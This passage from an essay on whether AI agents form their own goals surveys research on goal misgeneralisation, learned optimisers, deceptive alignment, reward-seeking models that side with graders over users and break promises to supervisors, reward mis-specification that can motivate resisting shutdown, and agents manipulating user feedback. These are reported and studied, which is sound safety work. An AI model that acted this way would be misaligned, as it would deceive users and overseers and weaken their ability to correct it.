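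Some agents also revised their own standards. Without being asked to juggle, one wrote a program to juggle two cubes and counted 50 successful rounds in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed that a single throw should take about 2.6 seconds to come down, so it must have been grabbing the cubes again just after letting go. Although nobody would have objected to the false record, the agent cancelled it and tried again under stricter rules.

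Cloos and colleagues call this play, and tested whether the agents had learned anything from it. They compared the thirteen agents with thirteen new ones that had the same model but empty notes. Each agent had an hour for each of four tasks:

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
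| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

Twelve cubes make only two five-cube towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. Nearly all of the experienced agents had discovered this.

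Since the model's weights had not changed, the advantage had to come from the notes. To confirm this, the researchers erased specific knowledge from three agents' notes and ran each version five times on every task. Without the rock trick in its notes, one agent built about two towers instead of six, while its other scores stayed about the same. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could not stack cubes reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers removed that note.

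The third agent had discovered that a cube goes much higher if you throw it mid-jump. Getting a cube onto the Spire took 19 minutes without that note and one minute with it. The researchers had not known this technique was possible on their island.

Notes can also keep an agent from learning. The agent that made pictures had written down, as a verified fact, that jumping was useless for climbing. It never got onto a raised platform, although all the other agents did.

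### Did the agents choose these goals?

The instructions described Eko as "naturally curious" and easily bored, so the agents may simply have been playing a part. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with a much shorter prompt that left out this description, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. They also gave the full description to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, and these did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. So the description was neither necessary nor sufficient for the varied behaviour. The model's training probably mattered more, although the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents also ran in different coding programs.

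The control group had only five agents, and they still received some encouragement. They had files with instructions for recording techniques and discoveries. They chose their own activities but often stopped, and an automatic message then prompted them to continue doing whatever they wanted. In earlier trials without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

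A choice that depends on instructions may still be the chooser's own, since a couple of sentences also changed which monsters people studied. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five older models. When choosing between two tasks, a model tended to pick the one for which it had separately reported more motivation. Promising $1,000 for a task made models more likely to choose it, and calling a task futile made them avoid it. People would probably respond similarly.

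The objection that the goals derive from human writing is harder to dismiss. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small model, Qwen3-4B, propose its own tasks on a computer. It made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common programming exercises. It also repeated tasks when it hadn't recorded doing them. The agents on the island chose more imaginative goals, but hearts, constellations and basketball come from human culture too.

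Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't explain everything, because the island was new and the agents learned things there that helped them later. This is convincing for techniques, such as the throw in mid-jump, but less so for goals, since an agent can learn a new way to throw while pursuing an old idea of what is fun. However, a child who takes up basketball has also copied the idea from other people, so a rule that excluded borrowed goals would exclude most human hobbies too.

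The agents' behaviour counts against the linking premise in one more respect. They were trained on fixed objectives, yet with no reward or task during the run, they came up with projects, dropped them and changed their standards for success. By this behavioural test they were *autotelic*, meaning that they generated and chose their own goals. It is much less clear whether they cared about any of these goals for their own sake.

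### The argument that only organisms have their own goals

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argued in 2022 that no algorithm could have goals of its own. They start, as Jaeger did in defending the linking premise, from an organism's need to keep itself alive, out of which its other goals develop:

1. A cell builds the membrane that holds it together, and it dies if it stops.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for the organism itself. Sugar matters to a bacterium whether or not anybody else is interested.
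3. The organism's needs turn the things around it into opportunities. A stone becomes a tool for an animal that wants to open a nut.
4. Nobody can list all the possible uses of a stone in advance, and an algorithm can work only with possibilities that somebody has defined in advance.
5. So only organisms can set their own goals and find genuinely new ways to reach them.

Step 4 is the easiest to test, and the island is evidence against it. The agents found a use for jumping that the designers had neither listed nor known about. Roli and colleagues could answer that the six commands and the simulated physics already made this use possible. But muscles and physics also limit what people can do, and we still say that people discover new uses for things. The island is far smaller than the real world, so a weaker version of step 4 might still be true, in which algorithms can find some new uses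 but far fewer than organisms can.

The first three steps are better supported. The agents on the island had nothing at stake. If one fell into the sea, it reappeared at the starting point, and it lost nothing by sitting still. They tended to stop, as one would expect of a system with no needs. But they did set goals once something kept them running, so a system can come up with goals without maintaining itself. At most, it has to maintain itself for the goals to matter to it, and neither the play nor the tests measured whether they did.

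A common reply is that evolution also set human drives from outside. If Ten and colleagues are right, these drives probably include a pull towards whatever people are learning fastest. So if an outside origin disqualifies a machine's goals, it also disqualifies many of ours.

Roli and colleagues have a reasonable answer. Evolution is not a person with plans, and hunger benefits the body that feels it, while a program's objective benefits whoever wrote it. But this changes the test from where a goal came from to whom it benefits, and people have many goals that don't help them stay alive. For example, we would normally say that a hunger striker's cause is their own, even though they may die for it.

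Perhaps such goals still count because they developed over the lifetime of a being that had to keep itself alive. If so, goals can end up very far from where they started. The argument contains no reason why this could happen to goals that began with the need to survive but not to goals that began with a training objective.

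## 2019 to 2026: what a system trained on a fixed reward comes to pursue

A system trained on a fixed reward can learn to pursue a goal that nobody specified. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation* because the agent kept its abilities on the new levels but used them to pursue something other than the coin.

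The reward formula was correct, since it rewarded only collecting the coin. But as long as the coin stayed on the right, seeking it and running right brought the same reward. If the designers had put the coin elsewhere in one level out of 100, with a reward of 1 per coin, an agent that always looks for the coin would average 1, and one that always runs right would average 0.99 if it missed the coin in those levels. That difference would tend to steer training toward the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure rarer, but this remedy works only if someone has noticed the ambiguity beforehand.

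The result is a problem for both sides of the argument about fixed objectives. The agent in effect had a final goal that its designers never gave it, so a fixed loss does not determine what a system ends up pursuing. But the agent did not choose the goal of running right, and it could not reconsider that goal.

### Optimisers inside networks

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the general problem in 2019. Training is a kind of search, which tries changes to a network and keeps those that lower the loss. They asked what would happen if the finished network also searched, comparing possible actions by some measure of its own and picking the best. They called such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser. Designers then have to ensure both that the loss expresses what they want and that the network's own measure matches the loss.

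"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) predicted that training on varied tasks would favour learned optimisers, which are networks that themselves search for solutions. A network trained on one maze can memorise the turns, but memorising routes through a million mazes would take far more memory than storing a method of finding them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) treated *deceptive alignment* as the most worrying case. Suppose a network has a goal that extends beyond training, and understands that training will change that goal if it scores badly. It can then protect the goal by scoring well until training ends. Neither its loss nor its behaviour during training would warn the designers.

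The main objection is that a network need not contain a search or a goal. The CoinRun agent may have only habits, such as moving right and jumping at gaps. We can predict its behaviour by assuming that it wants to reach the end of the level, even if it doesn't store this goal anywhere or compare actions against it. The 2019 argument rested mostly on reasoning about what training might produce, with no clear example from a real network.

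### Plans in a chess network and a puzzle solver

Researchers have since found something like search inside trained networks. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained in the style of AlphaZero, with the program's search switched off. Suppose the best line begins with a knight sacrifice that works only because a rook gives checkmate two moves later. The network might only recognise that such sacrifices tend to be good, or it might also represent the rook move.

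To find out, the researchers altered the network's internal signals for one square at a time and measured how its choice of move changed. Altering the squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect. They also trained a *probe*, a simple program that tries to read information from those signals. In positions where the network favoured a single line of play, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

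Leela's training may have made this easier to learn. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network learns to predict the results of a search that people designed, so it may have absorbed some of that search.

A 2025 study by Thomas Bush and colleagues avoids this difficulty. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search or model of the game. The researchers could still use probes to read from its network where it would walk and which way it would push each box. The plans seemed to grow from the boxes and the marked squares at the same time until they met. When the researchers wrote a different plan into the network, the agent tended to follow it.

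TD-Gammon's sub-goals were only preferences between positions, but the Sokoban agent held a plan and acted on it. This is good evidence that training on a fixed reward can produce planning. It doesn't show that a network can have a final goal of its own, because the plans in both studies served the task the network was trained on. The CoinRun agent did pursue a stray goal, but that study gave no evidence that the agent used search.

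### Reward as a force that shapes behaviour

Many discussions assume that an agent trained on reward will want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that it usually won't. In the simplest methods of the kind Turner considers, an action a in situation s changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α · G · ∇_θ log π(a | s)

G is the return that followed the action, α is a small step size, and the last factor is the direction that makes the action more probable. The return therefore determines how strongly training reinforces what the network just did, but the formula does not require the network to represent reward.

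Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so the reward doesn't strengthen them. The robot might later work out that the button changes its behaviour. Turner thinks it would then have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to press the button instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

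One reply is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for any goal that correlates with reward. If the target is the only red object in a room, agents that pursue red objects earn as much reward as agents that seek reward itself. Some theorems guarantee that training finds the policy with the highest return, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. An agent may not do so, just as a person can avoid trying cocaine and never become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be.

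The argument is much less secure for language models. A robot that starts with random weights has no reasoning about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward. If it predicts what the grading program will check, and this raises its score, the same formula strengthens that prediction. Turner did not analyse language models, and conceded that a wide range of tasks might reinforce reasoning about reward because it would be useful in all of them.

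### Models that side with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models pursue the approval of their *grader*, the automated process that scores their output. This is hard to see in ordinary behaviour because, if the grader rewards what users want, a model trying to please the grader will act the same as one trying to help the user.

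In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but stray text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model decides to ignore the user and answers 4. Examples like this don't show how often models put reward ahead of the user's request, and a model may treat a mention of the grader as a test.

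The researchers therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents, according to which graders reward one style of Python code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The styles were equally good, for instance two ways of building a list. If R is the share of programs written in style f, then

gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

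A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties had to disagree because models otherwise assumed that everyone agreed. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented EU law and concluded that the leadership must support it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method usually identified the right party. On short programming tasks, the model trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 percentage points. But the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, which had started out favouring the grader.

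They then studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could only complete its task by using it. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. They broke the promise this often:

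| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty had come to depend on what it thought would score well. When it believed that graders reward honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early model did, so it was not simply less honest. Good behaviour on a safety test would therefore be weak evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it.

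Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions had just learned more from the documents, but concluded that this did not adequately explain the results. They cannot tell whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The second would be close to Hubinger's deceptive alignment, but the experiment does not show that the models had such a plan.

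The gap also grew in models that had learned to exploit flaws in their grading. It rose from 33 to 86 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which had developed a weaker habit of doing so. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues) links such training to unauthorised cyberattacks, which the model had never carried out before.

But the increase during training may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute the result for o3, but it suggests that a fixed reward need not produce a reward-seeker. The amount or variety of training could explain the difference.

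### Why varied training may favour seeking reward

In theory, variety in the training tasks should matter. Suppose a model makes 1,000 training attempts at one kind of task. Training can reinforce a trick that works only on that kind of task up to 1,000 times, and it can reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader rewards just as often. If the designers spread the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, training can reinforce each specialized trick at most ten times, but it can still reinforce the general habit up to 1,000 times.

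The essay *Physics of RL* analyzes this with a simplified mathematical model. Each attempt uses either reasoning about reward or a skill specific to the task, and both can eventually achieve a perfect score. Whichever approach does better becomes more common, and each approach improves faster the more often the model uses it. With a single task, reasoning about reward wins if it has a large enough head start or improves fast enough to catch up.

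When many tasks are similar, progress on one helps with the others. If reasoning about reward transfers well between tasks and gives an advantage on average, a large enough variety of tasks can make it become dominant even if it was very rare at first. The rarer it was, the more tasks this takes. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that a model that reasons about reward doesn't benefit from getting better at a task directly.

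Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, gives a more formal account of why traits become more common during training. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers tested their framework on language models, but this does not yet show that varied training made o3 side with its graders.

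A reader of *Physics of RL* reasonably objected that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks without involving reward-seeking. Training on a variety of tasks should favour all general skills, including honest problem-solving. Thinking about the grader has an extra advantage only where it earns reward that solving the problem would not, for example when the grader has flaws or the instructions leave out what the grader checks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a simple goal that needs no further reasoning about what high scores are good for, although the same is true of some related motives.

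If the prediction is right, the plan to reach general intelligence through fixed rewards has a problem. XLand's designers used a wide variety of tasks because a narrow range produces a specialist. The same variety might produce a system that approaches each task flexibly but has a high score as its final goal. Such a system would resemble the one that critics of fixed objectives describe, except that it could be extremely capable.

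### When a means becomes an end

In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. Keys were scarce during training, so it was always worth picking them up. When the researchers tested the agent with plenty of keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need, as if collecting them were an end in itself.

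Designers can cause the same mistake by rewarding the means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how bad the result can be in an example with three states, which we can picture as the year of a robot gardener:

- In winter the reward is 0. At each step, the robot can try to move on to spring, and succeeds with a small probability ε.
- In spring the robot digs, at a reward of −1. It can keep digging for as long as it likes or go on to the harvest.
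- At harvest the reward is a large number M, and then winter returns.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. Winter then lasts 100 steps on average, so a full year takes 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Now suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 5 for digging, because digging leads to a harvest:

| What the robot does | True reward per step | Reward per step with the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the whole year | 99/102 = 0.97 | 105/102 = 1.03 |
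| Digs forever | −1 | 5 |

The robot digs forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. Any digging reward above about 1 has this effect, even though the harvest is worth 100.

In general, let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues say that a mistaken reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, after rescaling,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

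for some β above 0 and up to 1. They prove that however small β is, a large enough M and a small enough ε make digging forever the best policy under r̂. The danger arises when the end is valuable but hard to repeat, and the means is costly but easy to repeat.

A designer can safely use the same values as potentials in the shaping theorem, because the robot then gains nothing by standing still with a spade.

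Developers can make this mistake even when they don't write the reward function by hand. They often train it on people's choices between short examples of behaviour, and assume that people choose the example with more reward. But people also consider what will happen next. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may hate vegetables but want to stay healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, then with unlimited data the standard method learns V*, up to a constant. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

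They also imagine a person who wants to shut an agent down. If the agent gets some reward for each step towards shutdown, it could collect more by staying on and repeating those steps. This reason to resist shutdown would differ from the usual one, which is that staying on helps the agent achieve some other goal.

These theorems concern mistakes in a reward that people write or teach, and an agent that creates its own sub-goals might avoid them. It could drop a sub-goal such as digging as soon as it stopped improving the main return, as Sutton and colleagues' options do. But the keys example shows that this doesn't happen automatically. If training stores a sub-goal as a habit and the agent no longer checks what it was for, the agent can keep pursuing it after it stops being useful.

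### Can anyone write a safe reward?

In 2025 Steven Byrnes argued that Silver and Sutton's proposal for agents that learn from experience has no satisfactory answer to the question of what a system trained on reward will pursue. In the discussion under *Physics of RL*, a reader imagines a version of Silver and Sutton's health assistant powerful enough to raise the measurements it is scored on by threatening to kill its user for not exercising. Such a threat might score higher than recommending moderate exercise.

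Byrnes worries that a capable agent can also manipulate the user feedback that should correct such mistakes. An agent might learn to get good feedback by deceiving users or controlling what they report, so the correction would fail when people most needed it.

Byrnes doesn't expect this to stop companies from making useful agents. When people notice that an agent lies, they can penalise lying and try again. But an agent's good work is weak evidence that it shares people's goals. Slave owners profited for centuries from the work of people who would gladly have been rid of them. Repeated correction could miss the dangerous case, an agent that behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving.

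Fixed rewards can be easier to inspect than goals that a system forms in its weights, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. When the reward is a written formula, anyone can add up the rewards around the circling bicycle's path, or compare the gardener's two policies, and find the mistake before building anything. Goals in a system's weights have no formula to check. But a reward learned from human choices is also a neural network, so fixing it does not make it readable. In CoinRun, inspecting the reward would not have revealed the problem, because the reward was correct.

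The sub-goals a system sets itself are sometimes easy to inspect too. People could read the Fermat agents' shared database and the island agents' notes. But a written plan doesn't record everything that drives a model. Højmark and colleagues report that monitoring Claude Opus 4.8's internal signals revealed signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

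The argument for adjustable rewards is that people can correct them when something goes wrong. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations, and reported broad improvements in alignment. This kind of correction works best if the model comes to value the traits. If it mainly seeks reward, it may learn only that graders now check for honesty, and behave as before when it expects no check. Højmark and colleagues give this as one reason reward-seeking could be hard to remove.

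Who adjusts the reward also matters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small language model set its own rewards. The model answered questions, mostly about itself or moral dilemmas, and scored each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Training made higher-scoring answers more likely but did not directly reward the model for giving high scores.

Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order, and every run ended somewhat differently. Some versions claimed to have feelings, one answered as a loyal Party member, and another began writing that its answers deserved full marks. This was a toy project with a 2-billion-parameter model, and a more capable model might judge itself more sensibly. But because the model was its own judge, each change to it also changed the judging, so a version that had drifted could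 give high scores to its new behavior.
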